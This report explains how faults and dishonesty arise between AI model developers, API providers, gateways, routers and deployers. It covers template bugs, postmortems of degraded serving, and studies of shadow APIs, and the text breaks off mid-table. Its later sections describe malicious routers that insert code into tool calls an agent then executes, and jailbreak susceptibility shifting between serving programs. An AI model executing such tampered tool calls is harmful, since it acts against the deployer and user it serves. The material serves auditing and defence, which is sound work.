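# Risks at the boundaries between AI model developers, API providers and deployers, and how to audit them

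## Who builds, serves and deploys an AI model, and what passes between them?

Several organisations usually contribute to an AI product such as a customer-service chatbot. A *model developer* trains the model and then either releases its weights, the numbers produced by training, or offers access to it. An *API provider* runs the model on its servers and answers requests sent through an API (application programming interface), the agreed format in which one company's software calls another's. A *deployer* builds the model into a product or uses it in its own work. One company may hold two or all three of these roles. When different companies hold them, each tests mainly its own part, so the product can fail even if every part passes its tests. An *interface* is a point where one party's component hands something to another's. Auditing the interfaces means checking whether each party received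 what it assumed it was getting.

The product also includes more than the model. BSA, the software industry's trade association, compares the model to an engine and the finished system to the car around it in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*. BSA also divides the deployer's role between "integrators", who build a model into an application, and the businesses that use the application. This report uses "deployer" for both where the difference does not matter.

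### One message, there and back

Suppose an online furniture shop, the deployer, runs a chatbot. It rents the model from a cloud company, the API provider. A third company, the developer, built the model. A customer tells the chatbot that a sofa arrived with a torn cushion and asks for a refund.

The message enters through the product interface, in this case a chat window. In a step called retrieval, the shop's software searches the shop's files and attaches whatever looks relevant, perhaps the returns policy and the order record. The software also places a *system prompt* before the message. This contains standing instructions, for example to stay polite and to pass any refund above £200 to a human. The customer usually sees neither the documents nor the instructions.

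When several parties instruct one model, somebody has to decide whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for model behaviour, describes a chain of command in which every instruction has an authority level, and neither deployers nor users can override the hard rules at the top. It also acknowledges that a model can rely only on the current interaction and rarely has information about the safeguards around it. So the model in the furniture chatbot may refuse something that the shop's own checks would have caught anyway, or allow something because it wrongly assumes that a later check exists.

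In many products, the request next passes through a *gateway*, software that forwards requests, holds the access keys and tracks costs. The shop may run the gateway itself or rent one. Whoever operates it can read and alter everything that goes through. Even alterations not meant to do harm can stop features from working. Anthropic's *Feature availability*, a documentation page for its programming tool Claude Code, warns that some features work only if the gateway forwards requests intact to Anthropic's own API.

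The request then arrives at an *endpoint*, a network address at which an API provider serves one named model. The provider's software pre-processes the request. It may check the format, screen for abuse, discard settings it does not support, or add instructions of its own. The shop knows only what the provider chooses to document about this step. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, describes how every organisation in the chain can add a prompt but can see only what it added itself.

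A model receives its input as a sequence of *tokens*. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, which the software represents as a number from a fixed vocabulary. The *chat template* is the rule that turns the list of messages (system prompt, customer's question, earlier answers) into one such sequence, with special marker tokens to show where each speaker begins and ends. Templates can differ even between models built from the same base model. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many openly released models, gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. One uses a pair of markers around each user message, and the other uses a marker naming each speaker. According to the guide, performance drops drastically with the wrong markers. The developer sets the template during training, but whoever serves the model has to apply it correctly.

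The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, the provider's software picks one, and the process repeats with the chosen token added to the sequence. *Sampling temperature* governs the pick. If token i has score z(i) and the temperature is T, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

with the sum running over all tokens j. Take two candidates with scores of 2 and 1, and ignore the rest. At T = 1 the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of selection, at T = 0.5 it has 88%, and at T = 2 only 62%. At T = 0, by convention, the software always takes the top score. At any higher temperature the same question can draw different answers from the same model, which makes life harder for anyone trying to test an endpoint from outside.

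The API provider may also have *quantised* the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision. This makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its outputs. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers reduces the values each number can take from 65,536 to 16, and reduces the memory needed for a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to about 35.

An output filter may inspect the answer before it is sent. The deployer and the provider can share this work. *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how the deployer includes the filter's configuration in its call and AWS applies the filter to both the user's input and the model's output.

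Sometimes the model outputs a *tool call*, a structured request such as "look up order 4417", instead of an answer. The model cannot carry out the request itself. In the furniture example, the shop's software does so and sends the result back in a new request, which travels the whole path again. One question about a sofa can take several of these round trips before the shop's software displays a reply. Other tools, such as web search, may run on the API provider's side.

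With three separate companies, control and sight divide roughly like this:

| Step | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Product interface | Deployer | User and deployer |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer | Deployer; API provider once they are in the request |
| System prompt | Deployer, with possible additions by the API provider | API provider sees all of it; deployer sees its own text |
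| Gateway | Deployer, or a company it hires | The gateway's operator |
| Pre-processing | API provider | API provider |
| Chat template | Developer writes it, API provider applies it | Anyone can read an open model's template; only the API provider sees how it applied it |
| Model | Developer trains it, API provider chooses the precision | API provider knows which version and precision is running |
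| Sampling settings | Deployer requests them, API provider applies them | Deployer sees what it asked for, API provider what it ran |
| Output filter | Deployer configures it, API provider runs it | API provider; deployer sees the result |
| Tool call | Deployer's software executes it | Deployer; API provider sees the request and the returned result |

The developer barely figures in the right-hand column. Unless it is also the API provider, the live conversation does not pass through its hands.

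### Who holds which role

In the simplest arrangement, one company builds, serves and deploys the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and the roles fall to teams under one management. Brown (2023) observed in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that even systems built in-house often depend on a network of outside contributors to training and development.

A developer can also serve its own model to other companies over an API. It then sees their requests but little of the products around them. For example, it sees the furniture shop's refund rules only as a paragraph in the system prompt, and it can't see what the shop's software does with the model's answer.

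When a cloud company sells another company's model, either company may run the service. AWS runs Amazon Bedrock, its service for using models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model, and AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that only AWS's Bedrock team operates. The developer cannot access those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. AWS customers can also buy the same developer's models through a service that the developer runs. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes one with AWS logins and invoices. Anthropic operates this service, which processes data outside AWS's boundary.

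Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates the service on Microsoft's cloud under both hosting options, one of which runs on Microsoft's infrastructure. With that option, prompts and answers that Anthropic retains stay on Microsoft's infrastructure, while safety-classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. The options also differ in function; code execution, for instance, works only when Anthropic hosts the model. The Microsoft-hosted version is the default wherever both exist. On Google's cloud, Google is the operator. Deployers who use Claude through a cloud supplier can therefore have quite different divisions of control, and an auditor would have to find out which one applies before asking anybody for logs.

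Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can download them and sell access to the model, choosing its own precision, software and template. The developer may not know that the service exists. One API provider may also run several versions of the same model. For example, the hosting company DeepInfra has offered Google's Gemma 4 31B through one endpoint at 8-bit precision and another that it labels "turbo".

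That last example comes from OpenRouter's manual, *Provider Routing*. OpenRouter has yet another role, that of a *router*, which takes a deployer's request for a named model and chooses which API provider will answer. By default it compares providers on criteria such as price, speed and reliability, then picks one at random, weighted so that providers close to the best get most of the traffic. Precision is not among the default criteria, so a deployer who cares about it has to set a filter, and one of the filter's values is "unknown". OpenRouter also displays what each provider does with user data, but cautions that this is to the best of its knowledge and not a definitive record.

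### The supply chain and its horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, named this pattern an *algorithmic supply chain*, in which several actors, linked by flows of data, contribute to the production, deployment, use and functioning of an AI technology. They argue that the outcome comes from the parties working together, so studying one company alone misses part of what produced it. An actor is upstream of those it supplies and downstream of those that supply it, and one company can be both at once.

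AI supply chains are large. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and extracted relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They prefer to call the result a network rather than a chain because loops are common. User data, for example, flows back up to improve the models. They acknowledge that their map is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals. The map also records links between companies, not the paths that requests take. The furniture shop might learn from it that its API provider rents servers from a particular cloud, but not where a particular conversation was sent.

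Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point in the chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn, but further out it may not know who is involved. Even when they know each other, API providers do not know the many settings in which customers use the model, and customers lack access to the model and often to information on its training and testing. The chain may also change each time it runs, for example when a router picks a provider at random.

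From this, Cobbe and colleagues conclude that effective risk management is difficult "if not impossible", since it needs knowledge of both production and deployment, and often nobody has both. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a conceptual argument, and some companies can see further along the supply chain than others. Microsoft Foundry, for example, returns two identifiers with each response so that support staff can trace a call through both Anthropic's and Microsoft's systems. But tracing a call after something has gone wrong helps less than knowing beforehand how the model was likely to behave in the shop's product, and Cobbe and colleagues still seem right that often nobody knows enough to predict this.

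What could move the horizon depends on why it exists. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason why knowledge of risks stays with the company that has it. More disclosure would help with that. It would help less in two other cases the paper considers possible, where the company doesn't realise it has created a risk, or where the risk comes from the interaction of several companies' technologies and appears only in use. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls this combined effect of interacting components a "cascade", and adds that what looks like a single component depends on who is looking. A content-moderation service may appear to be one component to an outside auditor, while someone with internal access finds a model, filters, review queues and layers of customisation.

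An *evaluation* measures behaviour by giving a model or product a set of inputs and scoring the outputs. In an *audit*, an auditor, preferably independent, compares a system or a company's claims with a stated standard and reports a judgement to people who will rely on it. Auditors use evaluations as evidence, alongside logs, contracts and interviews. A developer's evaluation of the bare model can be accurate and still not show how the furniture chatbot handles refunds, because the evaluation did not include the shop's documents, prompt and filter.

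### Data, settings and duties

What crosses an interface falls into three kinds, and they call for different checks.

*Data* is content, including the customer's message, the retrieved documents, the model's answer, the result of a tool call, and the weights a developer delivers to a cloud company. Both sides can record what they sent and received. If they keep these records and are allowed to compare them, they can find a mismatch.

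*Settings* determine how the receiving component treats the data. They include temperature, precision, the chat template and a filter's configuration. The system prompt is also a setting, because it governs every message that follows it, even though it is sent as ordinary text. A setting can arrive intact and have no effect. For example, OpenRouter by default can send a request to a provider that does not support one of the request's settings, and the provider will ignore that setting. (For a few settings, such as the response format, OpenRouter prefers providers that support them, if there are any.) The deployer can switch on a stricter rule that excludes providers that do not support every setting in the request. Without that rule, the deployer's log shows which settings it requested, but not whether the provider applied them.

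*Duties* are tasks that one party relies on another to perform, such as screening for abuse, keeping records, warning users and reviewing suspicious conversations. A duty may exist only in a contract or a manual page and leave no trace in the traffic, so comparing logs will not reveal a duty that each party believed the other had taken on. Which party is legally responsible for a duty is a separate question.

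All three kinds appear in AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic requires human review of what customers send and receive as a condition of access to Claude Fable 5 and its two successors on Bedrock. AWS is responsible for that review. It keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them. The deployer's requests to those models fail until it permits this by changing a retention setting. Even under the more permissive setting, AWS stores nothing for a model that permits zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic receives none of the conversations, so it can only learn how the review is going from somebody else.

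## How do faults arise at an interface when everyone acts in good faith?

Published debugging reports show five ways that competent work by several parties can fail when combined. Two components interpret the same format differently. A default changes, or differs between two pieces of software. A step that compensated for a known weakness is left out. A request reaches the wrong server. Part of the conversation's history is lost between requests. These faults often produce no error message. In most of the cases below, the server accepted the request and returned a fluent answer that was worse than it should have been.

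### Kimi K2 on vLLM

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K2 and also sells access to the model through its own API. Other companies can run the weights on vLLM, a free and widely used program for serving models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the results of Moonshot's API when running Kimi K2 on vLLM. The engineer used Moonshot's test for companies that serve its models, which consists of 4,000 requests. On Moonshot's API, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all with a valid structure. On vLLM, it made 248, of which 218 were valid. In most of the missing cases, the model wrote text without attempting a tool call.

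The largest cause was that vLLM dropped an argument that Kimi K2's chat template needed. The template ends the prompt with the markers that open the assistant's turn only if the serving software sets this argument, `add_generation_prompt`. Without those markers, the prompt ends after the user's message, and the model continues the text instead of answering it. As a security precaution, vLLM passes a template function only the arguments that the function declares by name, and Moonshot's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra arguments. The engineer found the problem by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it to a lower-level endpoint that applies no template, which eliminated most of the failures.

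Empty messages caused a subtler fault. A model may call a tool without writing any text, which leaves a message in the conversation history whose content is an empty string. vLLM converts message content into a uniform internal format, a list of typed pieces. Moonshot's template could handle only a string, so it printed the list itself into the prompt. The model received `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` instead of an empty string.

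The remaining cause was in vLLM's parser, which turns the model's output into a structured tool call. Kimi K2 labels each call with an ID such as `functions.search:2`, made up of a fixed prefix, the tool's name and a running number. The parser found the tool's name by splitting the ID at the full stop. Sometimes the model wrote only `search:2`, so the split failed and vLLM discarded an otherwise valid call. According to Moonshot's staff, the model commonly omits the prefix when the conversation history contains IDs in another system's format, which it imitates.

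Neither side was clearly wrong. vLLM's handling of undeclared arguments was deliberate, and Moonshot's own service worked. Both sides changed something. Moonshot rewrote the template to declare the argument and to accept lists as well as strings. The engineer proposed that vLLM let standard template arguments through and parse IDs more leniently.

Even differences much smaller than a missing argument can matter. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes models trained partly by reinforcement learning, warns that a mismatch between the training format and the production template as small as a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model. During training, the developers guard against this by rebuilding the conversation with the production template after each model output and checking that it exactly matches the stored text. This check protects the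 template only until it leaves the developer, so it would not have caught the fault with Kimi K2's template, which arose in someone else's software.

### Steps missing from the released weights

After Moonshot's fixes, the engineer ran the 4,000 requests again. The model now made 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 were valid and 318 had schema errors, meaning they did not fit the tools' declared format. (These figures are from the results table, but the write-up's text has 971 and 316.) The "overall success rate" in the table is 99.925%, because 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed. The outcomes of the original, broken run also add up to 3,997, so anyone monitoring the service by counting completed requests would have seen no difference between the two runs.

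Looking into the remaining errors, the engineer found the model calling tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked. As the model writes a tool call, the Enforcer gives zero probability to every token that does not correspond to one of the tools in the request.

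Moonshot's API also avoided the ID problem by rewriting all earlier tool-call IDs into the official format before passing a conversation to the model, so the model never saw IDs in other formats to imitate. Moonshot's staff recommended that other companies do the same.

A company that downloaded Kimi K2 got the genuine weights but neither of these steps. Anybody who had evaluated Kimi K2 through Moonshot's API had measured the model together with the rewriting and the Enforcer, and had no reason to expect the result to depend on them. A contract or a manual could close this gap if the developer thinks to write down what its own servers do, but it is easy to forget a step that has always worked.

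Moonshot has since tried to deal with such faults earlier. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of later complaints about benchmark scores to other parties' use of the wrong sampling settings, and describes a tool for checking companies that serve Moonshot's models. Moonshot also changed the order of release for a later model, Kimi K3, which it announced in July 2026 with the weights scheduled for later that month. vLLM (2026) explains that the delay lets the developer finalise the weights, tokeniser and serving behaviour, and gives vLLM's engineers a stable version to test before the public downloads the weights. Selected companies also tried out the release code.

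That seems a clear improvement, but such joint testing covers only one serving program at a time. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 programs and services for running models in January 2026, 121 of them libraries that users host themselves.

### A workaround that hid another bug

A compensating step can also go missing inside one company. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently made its Claude models worse in August and early September that year. The hardest to find involved a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's TPU chips.

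To choose a token, Anthropic's software identifies the most probable candidates. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that on TPUs the software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround and later found that the cause was a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler could carry out some of the operations in 32 bits for speed. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable. As a simplified example, suppose one step records the highest probability as 0.4012, while another stores the same token's probability as 0.4004, the nearest value available in the 16-bit format. If the software keeps only tokens that reach the recorded maximum, it drops the most probable token.

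In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. However, the workaround had also been masking a bug in the compiler. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the most probable tokens, which was supposed to risk small errors only among the least probable candidates. The compiler bug sometimes made this search return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a chip processes together). The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

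Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company then switched to an exact search, even though it was slightly less efficient.

Nobody had a full list of what either compensating step did. A company downloading Kimi K2 knew less about Moonshot's ID rewriting than Anthropic's engineers knew about their own workaround. The engineers knew why they had added it, but even they could not tell what would break without it.

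Another of the three bugs was a misconfiguration. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a setting to its TPU servers that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. Users could at least see this error, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

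### Requests on the wrong servers

The postmortem's remaining bug was in routing. Anthropic was preparing a group of servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could take in up to a million tokens at once. From 5 August, some ordinary requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing, the software that spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected.

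By contrast, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not reach either cloud platform. Two deployers using the same named model in the same week could therefore have disagreed about whether anything was wrong with it, and each could have been right about the platform they used.

Percentages of requests also understate how badly some users were affected, because routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server. One user could have a whole session spoiled while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of users of the programming tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

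### Defaults that change or differ

Anthropic's next postmortem also concerned Claude Code, but this time the model and the API were sound. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces several weeks of complaints to three changes in the software between the user and the API. Anthropic had made a mistake as a deployer, and an auditor who tested only the API would have found nothing wrong.

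One of the changes was to the default value of a setting that Claude Code sends to the API, which controls how much effort the model spends on reasoning before it answers. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much faster answers. Anthropic announced the change in the product and made the setting easier to find. Most users left it at medium, and many complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

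This change was hardly secret, and arguably it was an unpopular trade-off rather than a fault. It is relevant to auditing because a user could keep the same product, model name and habits and get a different result. Outside monitoring can also miss such a change. *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, an October 2026 commentary from Tech Trenches, describes a public tracker that puts the same 78 questions to Claude Opus 5.5 through Claude Code every day. The tracker sets the effort level itself to keep the comparison fair, so it would not detect a change in the default level.

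A product's system prompt also works like a default. On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor. To go with the release, it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Older models, including Sonnet 4.6, had also received the instruction, although it was prompted by the wordiness of Opus 4.7. Anthropic now tells its engineers to restrict such instructions to the model they are meant for.

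Differences between two programs' default settings can do harm even if nobody changes them. Pape and colleagues ran five open models on five serving programs and a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, precision and hardware the same and the temperature at zero. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems on the reference program and 61.9% on Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines.

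Two of Ollama's defaults explained much of this gap. Ollama added a token to the start of the prompt, even though the researchers had supplied finished text and told the program not to change it. It also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This may reduce repetition in prose, but a model working through a calculation has to repeat numbers. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. These gains add up to more than the gap, so the two effects must overlap. Another model, Qwen3 4B, scored within 0.4 points on all six programs. The extra token did not affect it, because its template does not use one. Testing Ollama with only Qwen3 4B on these problems, or the DeepSeek model with only the reference program, would therefore not have revealed the gap.

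The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, also varied by 8.9 percentage points between serving programs. A developer's safety evaluation may therefore not hold when another company runs the same weights. Correcting the defaults would not remove every difference, because Pape and colleagues found smaller shifts, in no consistent direction, from rounding and the order of calculations. They tested only models of 4 to 30 billion weights, on machines they controlled, so their numbers may not apply to the largest commercial models.

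### Lost conversation history

A model keeps no memory between requests, so software has to resend the earlier messages for it to continue a conversation. For models that reason before acting, this history includes their reasoning, which records why they looked at one file or changed another.

The third change in Anthropic's April 2026 account damaged this record. The API caches recently processed prompts so that the next request in a conversation costs less. After a period of inactivity it discards them, and the next request has to process everything again, which can be expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, in which a single message sent after an hour's break in a 900,000-token session could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance. So on 26 March Anthropic changed Claude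 Code to remove old reasoning when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour.

It was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it do so at every subsequent turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. The model kept working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also meant that requests no longer matched the cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

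The API carried out the instructions it received. The change to Claude Code had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without finding the bug. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

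When the parties are different companies, history can get lost because the agreed format has no place for it. In October 2025, the Chinese developer MiniMax released M2, a model that reasons between tool calls and relies on getting that reasoning back with the next request. Many applications send requests to models in Chat Completions, a format that OpenAI introduced. MiniMax (2025) explains that this format did not support sending the reasoning back, so even applications that followed the format correctly dropped the reasoning every time. Many applications also left the reasoning out when another format allowed it.

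MiniMax published its scores with and without the earlier reasoning:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

The developer took these measurements itself and published them in an article recommending its own API, but the differences between benchmarks are still informative. A company that tested only on SWE-bench Verified would have seen a drop of about two points and might have put it down to chance. The furniture shop's chatbot has to look up an order, check the policy and then decide on a refund, which looks more like the tasks in Tau².

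MiniMax extended its version of the OpenAI format with a separate field for reasoning, which the deployer has to send back. NVIDIA, which also offers MiniMax's M2, instructs users in its model description to keep the reasoning, with its original tags, in the conversation history. Moonshot went further with its own reasoning models, and its API checks that the reasoning has been returned. This check lets the deployer notice a fault that would otherwise be silent, but only if the request goes to Moonshot's API rather than another company's.

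### Why the causes took weeks to find

In both Anthropic cases, one company trained the model, ran the main API and built the affected product. Although it could read nearly all the code involved, it still needed weeks to find the faults.

| Fault | Introduced | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Nonsensical tokens | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
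| Compiler bug | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9–10 |
| Lower effort default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Some of these fixes took longer to reach everyone. The correction for misrouting arrived on Bedrock only on 18 September.

Overlap was part of the problem, because each fault affected different users at different times and the complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints surged on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. In 2026, the company began investigating in early March, before two of the three changes had happened.

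Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems that users reported in 2025. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still be right, and admits that it also relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that misrouting cuts a model's score on a benchmark from 80% to 60%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 0.16 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard error (how far chance typically moves the score) is about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. If 16% are misrouted, the average falls by 3.2 points, which might attract attention, but only if the benchmark's questions pass through the same routing as customers' requests. For this reason, Anthropic promised to run its evaluations continuously on its production systems.

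Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the failures they were trying to reproduce. Another obstacle in 2026 was that many staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Anthropic has said that more of them will now use the public version.

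Both times, users noticed the problems before tests detected them, and some users investigated in detail. InfoQ describes an analysis by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which showed that the tool was doing less research before editing code and reasoning less deeply. These symptoms fit the causes that Anthropic later identified, although an outsider with only the session files could hardly have separated the effects of the three changes.

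Finding a fault can take even longer when it arises between companies. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in vLLM that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on one benchmark without any error or warning. In one example, Gemma 3 correctly calculated the cost of a food order as $29 on a reference program but gave $100 on vLLM, in equally confident prose. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found that vLLM was misapplying the model's attention mechanism, which determines what earlier text the model draws on at each step.

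It is less clear how common such faults are. Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, a similar program. About a quarter of the causes lay in how the program implemented or configured a particular model, which includes chat templates. The rest lay in the serving program's general logic, low-level calculations and numerical precision. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025), a study of bugs in vLLM and the Transformers library, found that the most common cause was one piece of code calling another incorrectly, at 48% in vLLM and 32% in Transformers. But these mistakes are highly likely to crash the program, which makes them easy to notice. Both studies count only reports that somebody filed, so they give little information about faults that users blamed on a bad model.

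Even a full explanation may not satisfy the people affected. On 14 April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny had answered complaints by pointing to the lower effort default. Anthropic had already fixed the history bug by then, but did not publish its full account until 23 April. A day later, another Fortune article (2026) described users who felt that the company had denied a real problem. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had trimmed idle sessions to save money and used speed as an excuse. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests this, and the company says there that it never degrades its models on purpose. But the commenter could not check this from outside, because the software sends the same requests and gets the same answers whether it discards reasoning by mistake or to cut costs.

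## What can happen when a party in the chain is dishonest or compromised?

A dishonest company can cause the same symptoms as a careless one. A chatbot's answers may get worse because somebody applied the wrong chat template, or because an API provider switched to a cheaper model. Intermediaries such as gateways, routers and resellers have the best opportunity to cheat, because neither the deployer nor the developer can see what happens on their servers.

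### What an intermediary can read and change

A gateway or router can read what passes through it, even when the connections are encrypted. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that even when a router is honest, the deployer's encrypted connection ends there. The router then attaches the key of one of its own accounts and forwards the request to an API provider over a second connection.

A dishonest router can answer with a cheaper model and keep the difference in price. It can also rewrite prompts and answers. Altering tool calls is the most dangerous, because the deployer's software carries them out. In the furniture shop, an altered call might send a refund to the wrong account. A coding agent may run commands on a developer's machine with all the developer's permissions. A router can also keep copies of conversations while returning good answers, and testing the answers would not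 reveal this.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, 2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers for malicious behaviour. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) adds that 18 routers misused credentials that passed through them.

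By contrast, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to programming requests. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues sent single requests that contained no secrets and never ran the tools that the answers called.

The researchers did find other discrepancies. Four resellers returned tool calls although the researchers had forbidden them in the request. For one question that the official API counted as 36 input tokens, three resellers reported about 4,400. These resellers may have added a long hidden prompt, or they may have inflated the count. At one of the three, the researchers could compare the account balance before and after, and they found that the reseller had charged for the extra tokens.

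Nine of the 20 resellers also differed from the official APIs on questions chosen because cheaper models tend to miss them. Seven of those nine were among the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, although a split this uneven could still be chance (p = 0.07). In the worst case, a reseller's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% correctly and the official one 100%. Even this gap does not prove that the reseller substituted another model, because a hidden prompt can also lower scores. In an early pilot, Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an explicit instruction about refusals.

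### Shadow APIs

Some resellers exist because developers do not sell in every country and official prices can be too high for students. OpenAI, for example, does not offer direct API access in China, Russia or Iran. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a *shadow API* as a reseller that sells access under its own keys or credits, gets around regional restrictions and does not document where it sends requests. The definition excludes routers that disclose their routing, such as OpenRouter.

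They measured how widely researchers use these services, starting with papers accepted in 2024 at two large conferences, ICLR and ACL. Among 2,113 papers with published code, they identified 92 projects that used a language-model API, 21 of which called a shadow API. They then searched the code-hosting site GitHub for other projects that called the same addresses, collected any new addresses from those projects, and repeated the search until they found no more. In total, they found 17 services used in 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review. Individuals who did not verifiably identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

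Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services, labelled A, E and H, that each sold the same eight models. They sent identical questions to the resulting 24 endpoints and to the official APIs, and averaged the results of three runs.

The largest gap was for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, it scored 83.82% through Google's API and an average of 36.95% through the three shadow API services. In one question, a patient in labour with major bleeding asks to leave a hospital that is not equipped for high-risk pregnancies. The official API gave the correct answer in all three runs, and the shadow APIs gave the same wrong answer in all nine. On a test of legal reasoning, the model scored 40 to 43 points lower through the shadow APIs. The gaps were smaller on maths and science questions, where service E averaged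 2.64 points below the official APIs and service A averaged 9.81 points below.

To investigate which models were really answering, Zhang and colleagues used *fingerprinting*, which compares an endpoint's replies to set questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed, meaning that their replies most resembled a different model from the one named:

| Sold as | Service A | Service E | Service H |
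|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
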